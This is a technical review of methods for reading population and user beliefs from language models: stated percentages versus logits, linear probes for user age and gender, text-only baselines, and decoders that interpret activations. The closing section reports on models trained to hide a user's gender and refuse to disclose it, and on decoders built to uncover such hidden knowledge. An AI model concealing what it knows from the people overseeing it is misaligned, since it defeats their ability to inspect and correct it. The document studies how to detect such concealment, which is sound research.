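S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, equal shares))

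A perfect prediction scores 100 and equal shares score 0. There is no fixed lower limit of zero. In the invented example, the flat prediction scores 50 and the sharp one −100. (For the denominator, SimBench uses the average over each dataset, because a question on which people split evenly would otherwise mean dividing by zero.)

Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. These scores come from stated distributions for models with post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and from token probabilities for base models, which have not had that training.

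To check this choice, Hu and colleagues tried both methods on several post-trained models. Stated distributions scored higher for every model, and token probabilities often scored far below zero. Base models did relatively well with token probabilities. The best, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2.

The two methods used different questions. For token probabilities, the prompt told the model that it was a group of people and should reply with one of the options. For stated distributions, the prompt asked what percentage of the group would choose each option. A model that has to give one answer for a whole group can reasonably give the most common one every time. It will then assign that option a probability close to 100 per cent, even if it could have estimated the shares correctly. So some of the advantage of stated distributions probably comes from asking for the shares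 directly.

Extra reasoning does not explain the advantage, because the prompt for stated distributions told the models to write only the percentages. When Hu and colleagues let models reason first, scores changed little: Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5 and GPT-4.1 from 34.6 to 33.1, while DeepSeek-V3 rose from 32.9 to 33.2.

### One person or a whole group

Predicting a group's answers is different from predicting one person's answer. Suppose 70 per cent of people with a certain profile vote for one party and 30 per cent for another. If you have to name one party for each person, your best guess is always the first, and you will be right 70 per cent of the time. But if you add up those guesses, the first party gets every vote. If you instead give each person a 70 per cent chance of voting for the first party, the total is right, and the first party is still your best guess for each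 person.

Percentages can also be the better prediction for one person, depending on the score. In a review of synthetic survey data, Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give the expected squared error of a forecast v when the true chances are p:

Σ_j (v_j − p_j)² + 1 − Σ_j p_j²

Only the first sum depends on the forecast, and it is zero when v equals p. In the voting example, the expected error is 0.42 for a forecast of 70 and 30 per cent and 0.60 for a forecast of 100 and 0. Both forecasts have the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the top answer.

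#### Eight methods on the same voters

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on both tasks, using ten open models and 32 million simulated answers. They described real survey participants to the models, one at a time, and asked how each participant had voted or what that person thought about social change. To predict the answers of a group, such as women or the residents of one state, they averaged the predictions for its members.

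The table shows how much the scores of five of the methods differed from those of ordinary first-token probabilities on two of the four surveys. The score for individuals is F1 averaged over the options, so positive numbers are improvements, while the score for groups is total variation distance, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Individuals, US 2016 | Individuals, Germany 2025 | Groups, US 2016 | Groups, Germany 2025 |
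|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted choice | +0.148 | +0.218 | +0.045 | −0.287 |
| Restricted choice after reasoning | +0.138 | +0.196 | +0.061 | −0.312 |
| Stated distribution | +0.118 | +0.216 | −0.028 | −0.296 |
| Free text, classified afterwards | +0.127 | +0.184 | +0.072 | −0.306 |
| First token after "My answer is" | +0.013 | +0.059 | +0.049 | −0.202 |

Ahnert and colleagues conclude that restricted generation works best overall. They count stated distributions as restricted generation because they also forced the percentages into a fixed format. Restricted choice predicted individuals' answers best on three of the four surveys, and stated distributions predicted groups' answers best across all four combined.

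The case against token probabilities is weaker for the American vote, where no method predicted groups significantly better than first-token probabilities and some did significantly worse. The American question had three options (Clinton, Trump and not voting), while the German one had ten. The surveys also differed in language and country, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

The success of restricted choice also doesn't show that logits fail in general, because restricted choice still uses the model's token probabilities to pick an answer. It does so at a point where the format forces the model to name an option. First-token methods often produced invalid answers, especially with reasoning models, but with some larger models they predicted individuals' answers comparably well. None of the eight methods read the probabilities inside the fixed format, so the study doesn't show how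 well that would work.

First-token probabilities were also less consistent. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in four ways, with and without letters and in both orders, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.74 with restricted choice, 0.60 with stated distributions and 0.27 with first-token probabilities.

Hou and Wang warn against treating these results as a repeat of the earlier ones. Meister and colleagues asked about a group directly, whereas Ahnert and colleagues built each group from individuals.

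#### Limits on both tasks

Some people's answers are almost impossible to predict from a short description. The American survey included a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump and a strong Republican from Texas who reported voting for Clinton. A good group prediction includes some of these unexpected answers without having to identify who gave them.

Models predict a person's survey answers more accurately when they have more information about that person. Hou and Wang describe a study of 1,052 American adults in which models predicted 60.4 per cent of answers correctly from demographic details and 72.8 per cent when they also had an interview and other survey answers. When participants retook the survey, they gave the same answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so 72.8 per cent was not far from the practical limit.

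Even accurate percentages for a group don't show which answers the same people give. If half of a population supports a tax cut and half supports a new railway, the same half may support both, or each half may support only one. Studying such connections requires simulated people, or at least predictions about combinations of answers.

### Models trained on human behaviour

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games, personality questionnaires and related tasks. Some were general assistants, and others had further training on records of human behaviour. Centaur-70B, for example, is a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments.

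On one task, the models received a person's demographic details and predicted their answer to a personality question on a five-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol was right most often, for 32.4 per cent of people, compared with 24.7 per cent for Centaur. But the distribution of Centaur's predictions was much closer to the distribution of human answers. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions match, was 0.43 for Centaur and 0.88 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

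Those distributions came from collecting separate predictions for many people. When the researchers asked the models for percentages instead, the order reversed, with GPT-5.6 Sol's error falling to 0.39 and Centaur's rising to 0.78. Most general assistants also did better when they stated percentages. Centaur did better with separate predictions on all nine tasks that compared distributions, ranking second among the models with that method and last with stated percentages.

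Huang, Xie and colleagues report the same reversal for behaviour-trained models as a group, but Centaur is the only clear case. The other three behaviour-trained models they tested both ways did better with stated distributions on four, four and six of the nine tasks. The comparison also used written replies, not logits, and many of the general models could reason before replying.

The general assistants' predictions were too uniform, with too few representing unusual people. Among the leading assistants, the standard deviation was 53 to 70 per cent of the human figure, compared with 93 per cent for Centaur. But their average prediction was often at least as close to the human average as Centaur's.

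### Why the probabilities are too sharp

A difference between the two stages of training probably explains this. A base model learns to predict text, and the usual measure of its error, −Σ p log q, is lowest when its probabilities q equal the true frequencies p. If 60 per cent of similar texts continue with "yes" and 40 per cent with "no", the best prediction gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent.

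Post-training often rewards the model for replies that people prefer. If "yes" earns even slightly more than "no", the model maximises its reward by always replying "yes". Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, and the ideal result is then

q(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Starting from 60 and 40 per cent, a reward advantage of 1 for "yes" and a β of 0.5 would raise the probability of "yes" to 92 per cent. The new probabilities reflect which answer makes a better reply, as well as how common each answer is.

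Stated percentages can avoid this problem. "60 per cent yes, 40 per cent no" is a single reply, so training can make the model very likely to write it without changing the percentages it contains. Those percentages can reflect what the model has learned about other people, while the logits reflect what the assistant itself would say.

#### Evidence from training

SimBench offers some support, since base models did reasonably well with token probabilities and post-trained models did badly. When Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94) and became a loss on the most divisive questions.

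However, that comparison doesn't isolate what post-training did to the logits, because the base models' predictions came from token probabilities and the post-trained models' from stated percentages. It does suggest that stated percentages don't fully solve the problem, since post-trained models using them still did worse than base models when people disagreed most.

BehaviorBench comes closer to testing this explanation. It includes two Socrates models trained on social science surveys, each in two versions, one trained to imitate answers and the other trained on preferences between answers. For both models, the preference-trained version predicted individuals better on all eight tasks that measured this, but the imitation-trained version came closer to the human distribution on six of the nine tasks. This is consistent with preference training favouring the most likely answer over a realistic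 spread, although there are only two pairs of models.

#### "Speak vs. Know"

In *Speak vs. Know* (October 2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked three open models to answer the World Values Survey as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. The most likely answer differed between the logits and the stated percentages on 37 per cent of the questions.

Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option gets everything and 1 when all options get equal shares. Human answers averaged 0.77. When the prompts named no country, the logits were much too sharp, with entropies between 0.17 and 0.51, and the stated percentages were slightly too flat, with entropies between 0.83 and 0.87.

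But the stated percentages were hardly better at identifying the most common human answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for a neighbouring option, they scored 0.81 against the logits' 0.80 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.79 against 0.81 for Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.77 against 0.75 for OLMo-3.1-32B. The advantage of the stated percentages was therefore mostly in how widely they spread the answers. This supports the idea that the logits are too sharp more than the idea that they lack information the percentages contain.

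A model that predicts a flat distribution can also score well by accident. OLMo's stated percentages matched Mongolia's survey answers better than those of all but one other country or region, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread fairly evenly, so giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.863, compared with OLMo's 0.888. For the United States, equal shares would have scored 0.800 and OLMo scored 0.892, a much larger improvement.

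Liu and colleagues compared these scores with each model's knowledge of everyday life in 11 of the countries. In nine of twelve comparisons, the scores based on logits tracked that knowledge more closely than the scores based on stated percentages. Small differences may be due to chance with only 11 countries, but the result is a reason not to treat stated percentages as a pure measure of a model's knowledge.

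The study can't show that post-training caused the sharpness, because it included no base models. Evidence for that part of the explanation has to come from comparisons such as SimBench and the two Socrates pairs.

Liu and colleagues also combined the two distributions in a weighted average:

D = w · D_logits + (1 − w) · D_stated

The researchers chose the weight w so that the average would usually have the same top answer as the logits while staying close to the stated percentages. On six models and three surveys, averaging raised agreement with the logits' top answer from 71.6 to 95.6 per cent, but it also raised the distance from human answers from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent. The logits alone had a distance of about 51 per cent, going by the paper's combined scores.

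Whether the average is an improvement depends on what it is used for. The stated percentages were still the best of the three for predicting how a population will answer. But in a simulation where each artificial person gives one answer, the answers come from the model's logits, so a researcher who checks only the stated percentages may approve a model whose simulated people answer quite differently from those percentages.

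## Reading a user's age and gender with linear probes

Researchers can train a linear probe to predict facts about the person using a model, such as their age or gender. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this with Llama-2-Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), so that people could see what a chatbot had inferred about them. Their probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on new conversations. But in an October 2026 re-analysis, a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences did about as well on the same data.

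### Probes trained on invented users

Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with each user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable data from real people, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with specified kinds of users. For example, they told the model that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this.

They then added the start of a chatbot message to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

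The next token after that position would be the model's guess, so a researcher could also read the logits of "male" and "female" there, without training a classifier. The added words may affect the result, since they prompt the model to make a guess that an ordinary reply might not require. A second set of probes avoided this by reading the last token of the user's own message. They were slightly less accurate, at 91 to 96 per cent.

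Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could change the model's replies by steering it, which means adding a vector to its activations while it writes. They used the probes' weight vectors, which point from one kind of user towards another. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model in opposite directions to get two replies to each question, then asked GPT-4 to match each reply to a kind of user.

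GPT-4 answered 93 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly with vectors from the second set of probes, and 80 to 93 per cent with vectors from the first. Guessing would be correct at most half the time. In one case, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

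### How much the wording gives away

The re-analysis is by Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*. It adds a text-only floor, which is the accuracy a simple classifier reaches from the wording without using the language model. Garg's classifier received counts of single words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, weighted to emphasise distinctive ones. It learned from the same invented conversations:

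| Attribute | Always guessing the most common class | Text classifier | Probe after the added words | Probe on the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 classes) | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender (2 classes) | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education (3 classes) | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status (3 classes) | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All four probes that used the added words scored within the text classifier's margin of error, while the four that read the user's message scored below the classifier.

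Garg compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is the best prediction anyone could make from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the probe scores 0.94. The true ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which leaves headroom of 0.08. The probe recovers 0.02 of that, or 25 per cent (27 per cent from the unrounded figures). If the floor were random guessing instead, the probe would cover 88 per cent of the distance from 0.50 to 1.

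Even the 25 per cent figure is very uncertain. The floor's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put the probe's share anywhere from 45 per cent down to zero. With so little headroom, comparing the two accuracies directly makes more sense.

The clues are mostly in what the invented users write, since the text classifier scores 91 to 98 per cent from their messages alone. Some may come from the habits of the model that wrote the conversations. Garg's text classifier, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, scored 88 per cent for age, 76 for gender and 90 for socioeconomic status, compared with 93, 77 and 97 when it was both trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. Training on a different model's conversations therefore lowered the scores for age and socioeconomic status by 5 to 7 points but barely changed the score for gender.

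Chen and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to infer the users' attributes as a check on the data. Its answer matched the intended age group in 88 per cent of conversations, ten percentage points below both the probe and the text classifier. The mismatches were mostly between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The probe and the classifier probably did better because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples of how these two models write users in each group.

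### What activations can add to the text

A model computes its activations from the input, so two identical conversations produce identical activations. The activations therefore can't contain more information about the user than the conversation does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

I(user; activations) ≤ I(user; input)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A powerful enough text classifier could always match a probe, because it could run the language model as its first step.

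A probe can still beat a simple text classifier, because the model may combine clues that are hard to combine or add knowledge from its training. Garg found this with probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world from their names. Letter sequences alone explained 61 per cent of the variation, since spelling often indicates the region, while probes on two versions of Llama-2 explained 88 and 91 per cent. A short list of labelled names can't teach a classifier where every other town is, so the model must have supplied some of that knowledge. For places within New York City, spelling explained 33 per cent and the probes 22 and 36 per cent, so those results show little or no knowledge beyond what the names provide.

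Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, are a version of the random-label check described earlier. They test for memorisation, so they would not have caught the problem with the invented conversations. If every conversation had a random label, neither a probe nor a word counter could predict the labels of new conversations. Both would pass, even though the word counter doesn't use the language model.

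#### Does the model represent its user?

Garg's result shows that the probes' accuracy is not good evidence that Llama-2-Chat represents its user, though the model may still have such a representation. The conversations made the user's attributes obvious, so the probes could be equally accurate whether the model had inferred those attributes or only encoded the wording.

Probe accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. The rise suggests that the model's processing makes the attributes easier for a linear probe to read. But even the best layer only matches the text classifier, so the rise doesn't show that the model adds information that word counts don't capture.

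The steering experiment shows that these directions can affect Llama's replies, which change when someone adds a particular vector to its activations. The text-only baseline doesn't explain this result. Wording may be enough to predict a user's gender, but that wouldn't make the replies change when the vector is added. The experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on these directions when nobody is steering it, because adding a "female" vector may work much like adding the word "woman" to the prompt. Removing the information from the activations in ordinary conversations would be a more direct test.

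The vectors that steered the model best came from the less accurate probes. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its direction affects what the model writes.

### Probes, output probabilities and questions

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) compared all three ways of getting a prediction from the same models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They wrote the user's messages from templates to control every clue. In some conversations the user began with a statement such as "I am a 16-year-old", and in others with a plain greeting. The user then asked for advice over six rounds, about either neutral things, such as bread, or things people associate with a particular group.

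Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on the opening messages, followed by the same added words that Chen and colleagues had used. They included a "no information" class for users who hadn't described themselves. At the same position, they also checked which group's name had the highest output probability, which is a logit readout. They then asked the model directly ("What is my gender?") and indirectly, for example by requesting a social media biography with the user's pronouns. They counted an answer as correct only if it named the right group and no other.

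These are the percentages of correct predictions after six neutral rounds, when the user had stated their age or gender at the start:

| Model and attribute | Probe | Output probabilities | Direct question | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, age | 86.6 | 89.1 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Gemma, gender | 94.4 | 69.3 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama, age | 99.4 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama, gender | 94.3 | 77.2 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
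| OLMo, age | 66.6 | 87.2 | 24.6 | 42.6 |
| OLMo, gender | 44.1 | 90.4 | 4.3 | 43.8 |

Across twelve comparisons, which also covered race and socioeconomic status, output probabilities did better than probes in seven and worse in five. Asking the model directly did worse than both in all twelve.

However, the scores measure slightly different things, because the output probabilities had to favour one of the groups, while the probe could output "no information" and the model could decline to answer. When the model didn't give the correct answer, it had usually refused or mentioned no group. On indirect questions about age, Gemma named only the right group about 38 per cent of the time and only a wrong one 0.4 per cent, so it was almost always right when it named a single group.

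The counting rule also marked some correct answers as failures, because it rejected any reply that mentioned several genders and Llama tended to explain "non-binary" as neither female nor male.

#### When asking is more accurate

In another set of conversations, the user stated one gender and then talked about interests associated with another. When a man asked Llama about stereotypically female interests, the probe identified him as male in 60.6 per cent of conversations, "male" had the highest output probability in 31.2 per cent, and Llama answered the direct question correctly in 80.8 per cent. When a woman asked about stereotypically male interests, the probe identified her as female in 55.0 per cent, "female" had the highest output probability in 71.2 per cent, and Llama answered correctly in 97.6 per cent.

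A likely reason is that "What is my gender?" prompts the model to look for what the user said, while "I think the gender of this user is" prompts it to guess from the whole conversation. The difference may therefore come more from the question than from the method of reading the answer. The difference also did not hold for every model. Gemma rarely answered the direct question, and named the stated gender in only 7.2 per cent of the conversations with men and 4.4 per cent of those with women.

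#### Guesses without evidence

Readouts also produced confident predictions about users who had given no information. After a plain greeting and six neutral rounds, "female" had the highest output probability of the three genders in all of Llama's conversations. This is probably a default, like the label preferences in multiple-choice questions, because nothing in the text suggested the user was a woman. Llama's probe, which had a "no information" option, predicted "female" in 0.1 per cent of these conversations.

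But the age probes still made errors with that option. In the same kind of conversation, they predicted that the user was a child in about 90 per cent of cases for Llama and 100 per cent for Gemma. They were perfectly accurate on the opening messages they learned from, so the errors may have occurred because the probes didn't generalise to longer conversations.

Stereotyped interests did change the readouts. When users who hadn't stated a gender talked about stereotypically female things, Gemma's probe predicted "female" in 92.6 per cent of conversations, up from 35.6 per cent in neutral ones. The share of Gemma's answers to indirect questions that implied "female" also rose, from 20.4 to 40.2 per cent. When asked directly, Gemma never named a gender. These predictions can't be compared with a true gender because there isn't one, so they can show only what the model assumed (its revealed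 belief).

For men with stereotypically female interests, steering Gemma towards "male" raised the share of indirect answers that named only that gender from 46.4 to 81.4 per cent. But steering towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in their indirect answers. A direction that separates the classes well in training doesn't necessarily remove an assumption when used for steering.

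### Names and occupations

Training a probe on one kind of clue and testing it on another is one way around the problem of obvious wording. In Garg's re-analysis of probes for whether a statement is true, a text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored 49 per cent on Spanish–English translations, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 97 per cent. The wording that gave away the answer in one dataset didn't help in the other, so the probes must have been using something else.

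Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, used a similar design for users. They trained probes on four open models, using 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probe had to learn to distinguish the user's attributes from the other person's. They then applied the probes to users who gave only a name or an occupation.

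For Magistral 24B, the probe separated common male and female first names with an AUC of 0.989. Across 50 occupations, the probes' gender scores rose with the share of women in each job. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.87 for Qwen3 14B, 0.82 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.79 for Magistral. Class scores followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen.

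This is better evidence that the models contribute something. A word counter trained on "I'm a woman" can't learn from its labelled examples that most nurses are women, so it should do little better than chance on occupations, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report a text-only baseline to confirm this. The models probably learned the associations from their training text. In OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, the gender scores for occupations correlated at 0.80 with the share of women among people described in that data as doing each job.

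However, the target in these tests is a population statistic, not the user's own gender. A probe that classified every nurse as a woman would match the employment figures well but be wrong about every male nurse. The results show that the models link jobs and names to gender in line with population statistics, but they don't show how often a probe would classify an individual user correctly.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for effects on advice. GPT-5 refused more than 98 per cent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When the system prompt listed the user's favourite sport instead, it gave advice, and chose stereotypically male jobs more often for users with male-associated sports. The researchers interpret this as the model inferring gender and acting on it. But they had no access to GPT-5's activations, and a model could also link certain sports to certain jobs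 without inferring gender.

### Real conversations

Probes do much worse with ordinary users. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of real English conversations, about 34,500 in total, whose users had reported their own age, gender and other attributes. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and tested each probe only on users whose conversations were not in its training data.

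The researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which gives a rare group as much weight as a common one. The best scores were about 0.4 with all classes included, and about 0.7 when they reduced each attribute to two equally large groups, such as the youngest and oldest users. In some later layers, the probes usually beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common class.

The team also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer the users' attributes from one of the collections. They scored it by micro F1, which here is the share of correct answers. It scored 58.6 per cent for gender, against a baseline of 49.8 for always choosing the most common answer, and 70.4 per cent for whether the user was a native English speaker, against 58.9. It did no better than the baseline on the other five attributes. For age it scored 50.5 per cent against 52.8, and it never guessed that anyone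 was 55 or older. Kimi is a different model and was scored by a different measure, so we can't tell from these figures whether asking or probing works better.

Low scores could mean that the models fail to use the available clues, or that one conversation contains too few of them. Garg demonstrated the difference with small models trained to combine the results of several simulated studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, the variation a probe could explain fell from 64 to 40 per cent because the new data contained less information. The ceiling fell from 82 to 47 per cent, while the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered rose from 78 to 82 per cent.

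The highest accuracy a probe could reach on the real conversations is unknown, but it is probably low, since people rarely mention their age or gender when asking about travel or recipes. In the larger collection, about three quarters of the conversations also began with a prompt that the researchers supplied, which removed another possible clue.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues then asked three models for advice at the end of these conversations, including what salary the user should request. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the average gap between the two groups furthest apart was about $360. Recommendations for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000, and the topic best predicted the difference. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talking about a job search lowered it.

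Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. A model can therefore treat age groups differently without inferring anyone's age. Similarly, a probe trained on real conversations could seem to detect age when it is detecting the topics that young people tend to raise.

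## Asking the model who its user is: the Transluce comparison

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, tries to measure what a language model assumes about its user, which a probe trained on users' real ages or genders can't show. The researchers trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. They compared it with a linear probe and with two ways of asking the first model directly. On real conversations, the decoder predicted gender better than asking did, but for the larger of the two models they studied, the gap is probably due in large part to the model's tendency to avoid naming a gender.

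### What the model's advice assumes

If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model sends them to an office in Tokyo, the model is assuming they live in Japan. If it suggests a dress for a friend's wedding, it is assuming the user is a woman. Choi and colleagues call this kind of assumption a revealed belief.

To measure a revealed belief, they add a follow-up question to a conversation and collect several replies. GPT-4.1-mini then judges which value of the attribute each reply assumed, choosing from a list that includes "none of the above". The researchers read the judge's probabilities for the answer letters, with the options in several random orders, and average them:

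p(a) = average over replies and orders of P(judge picks a | reply)

The value with the highest average is the revealed belief. A logit readout of one model therefore measures the behaviour of another.

Most of the data is synthetic. In the SynthSys dataset, a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) reveals one of 80 user attributes, and the user asks something that depends on it. For example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat.

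Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the intended value and its probability was more than 0.01 higher than with an empty system prompt. The second condition removes examples where the model would have assumed the value about as strongly by default. For example, if a model's replies assume an American user with a probability of 0.900 when the system prompt is empty and 0.905 when it mentions Ohio, the replies are almost no evidence of what the model inferred from the prompt. Only a fifth of the 399,232 candidate examples met both conditions for Llama-3.1-8B, and a quarter of 421,632 for Llama-3.1-70B.

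In a second dataset, SelfDescribe, users describe themselves in stereotyped ways, such as saying they need a bowl of kimchi stew every morning, and ask for a Wikipedia-style infobox about themselves. The researchers write the start of the reply, up to "country =", so that the model has to name a country. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same technique and describes its dataset as "relatively contrived".

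The third dataset is PRISM, a collection of real conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, which Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues also used. Most follow-up questions biased the answer. For example, when asked for a story about the user, the Llama models almost always wrote about a woman. Choi and colleagues found only two requests that didn't bias the answer, one for an infobox and one for an obituary, and these worked only for gender in the 8B model. For that model, they kept a conversation if both requests produced the same gender, whether or not it was the user's own.

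Asking for an infobox or an obituary is an indirect way of asking about gender, so on PRISM revealed belief is hard to separate from asking. The story request also gave different answers from the other two, which suggests the model may not have a single settled belief. Choi and colleagues accept that a model's "true" representation of its user may not be well defined, and aim to predict the model's behaviour instead.

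### Four readings of the same model

Choi and colleagues use two methods that they call "directly asking". In the free-form version, they ask the model a question such as "What gender do you think I am?", take one reply at temperature 0 and have GPT-4.1-mini classify it. The multiple-choice version adds a list of options, but it is actually a logit readout (generative classification), averaged over several wordings and option orders.

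The linear probe reads the middle layer at the last five tokens before the reply. The decoder takes more steps:

1. The researchers run the subject model on a conversation and record its activations at the user's message.
2. They give the decoder a row of question marks as long as the recording, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
3. They overwrite the decoder's activations at the question marks with the recorded ones.
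4. They train a small set of added weights to make the right answer more probable.

The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, because the team had found earlier that models are better at interpreting their own activations than those of other models. With h as the recorded activations, training maximises the average of

log p_decoder(answer | question, h)

The decoder never receives the conversation as text. In training, the recordings also left out the system prompt, so the decoder couldn't read the attribute from the tokens that stated it. In the tests, it answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers again compared the logits of the answer letters.

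The comparison was unequal because the decoder received the whole user message, while each probe received only five tokens. However, some of the probes were trained on examples from the same dataset as the test, and the decoder was not.

### Gender in real conversations

For Llama-3.1-8B on PRISM, the decoder matched the user's true gender in 61 per cent of conversations, while asking the model did so in 56 per cent. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief in 73 per cent, which was better than a linear probe trained on true genders. If both decoder figures cover the same conversations, the decoder matched the revealed belief but not the true gender in at least 12 per cent of them, so the revealed belief was wrong at least that often.

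The five-point advantage over asking is not very secure. The error bars reflect differences between three training runs of the decoder, not how much the result depends on which conversations were in the test. PRISM also has about five conversations per person, so the conversations are not independent.

On the other datasets, asking the 8B model often worked well, especially with multiple-choice questions. Choi and colleagues suggest that this model may have had too little refusal training. When users described themselves, free-form asking predicted country, occupation and religion better than decoders that had not been trained on related attributes. Asking tended to do worse on gender, which the researchers attribute to gender being a more controversial topic.

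For Llama-3.1-70B on PRISM, the decoder matched the true gender in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 26 per cent for free-form asking and 6 per cent for multiple-choice asking. The gap is much larger here, but the decoder's own score is poor. Always guessing the most common gender scored 49.8 per cent in Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues' study. The two studies may have used slightly different sets of conversations, but the decoder did about as well as a constant guess, and asking did much worse.

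### How refusals count

When the model declines to guess a user's gender, the judge's only suitable option is "none of the above". That never matches the user's gender, so a refusal counts as an error. The probe and the decoder give a prediction for every conversation. For free-form asking, the score is therefore

accuracy = share of conversations answered × accuracy of those answers

If the 70B model were right 56 per cent of the time when it named a gender, a score of 26 per cent would mean that it named one in only 46 per cent of conversations. Choi and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were refusals, so the actual share is unknown.

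Written refusals can't explain the 6 per cent score for multiple-choice asking, because the researchers began the reply with "The answer is" and read the next token's logits. Picking at random from three genders would score about 33 per cent, and always picking "male" or always picking "female" would score far more than 6. The model must have favoured an option that is rarely correct, which could be "non-binary" or "none of the above". *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) prints a sample gender question from this data that includes "None of the above" as a fourth option. A model forced to choose a letter can still avoid guessing a gender if one of the letters offers that option.

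In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, a later Llama model of the same size, inferred gender from chat logs with a weighted F1 of 0.76. It had each user's chat history instead of a single conversation, which makes the task easier. Its guesses relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical topics as male, and it classified half of the women as men. Still, the result makes it less likely that the earlier 70B model's low scores on PRISM come from an inability to guess.

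Even rare refusals can affect a model's score. Kimi K2.6, which scored 58.6 per cent for gender on PRISM, refused to answer for 530 of the 8,011 conversations. If the score covers only the conversations it answered, counting the refusals as errors would lower it to about 55 per cent. That drop is almost as large as the decoder's advantage over asking on the 8B model.

Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. Their evidence comes from one attribute in two models from the same family, which may also have differed in how readily they refuse. A developer could make a model answer or decline such questions regardless of how capable it is.

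Refusals should count as errors for someone who needs a prediction for every user, because a refusal is then as useless as a wrong answer. But a model that refuses may still have the information, so a test of whether the model has information it doesn't express should report the share answered separately from the accuracy.

### Models trained to withhold a user's gender

When an ordinary model refuses to answer a question, it is hard to tell whether the model has the information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using models trained to have it. The researchers trained some versions of Gemma-2-9B to treat every user as a woman, and others to treat every user as a man, when answering questions such as how much iron the user needs. They also trained the models to decline when asked "What is my gender?"

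In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested more general decoders than Transluce's on these models. They trained the decoders on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes/no classification and predicting nearby text. On three tests with models trained to keep secrets, including the gender test, their decoders beat every earlier method that uses a model's internals.

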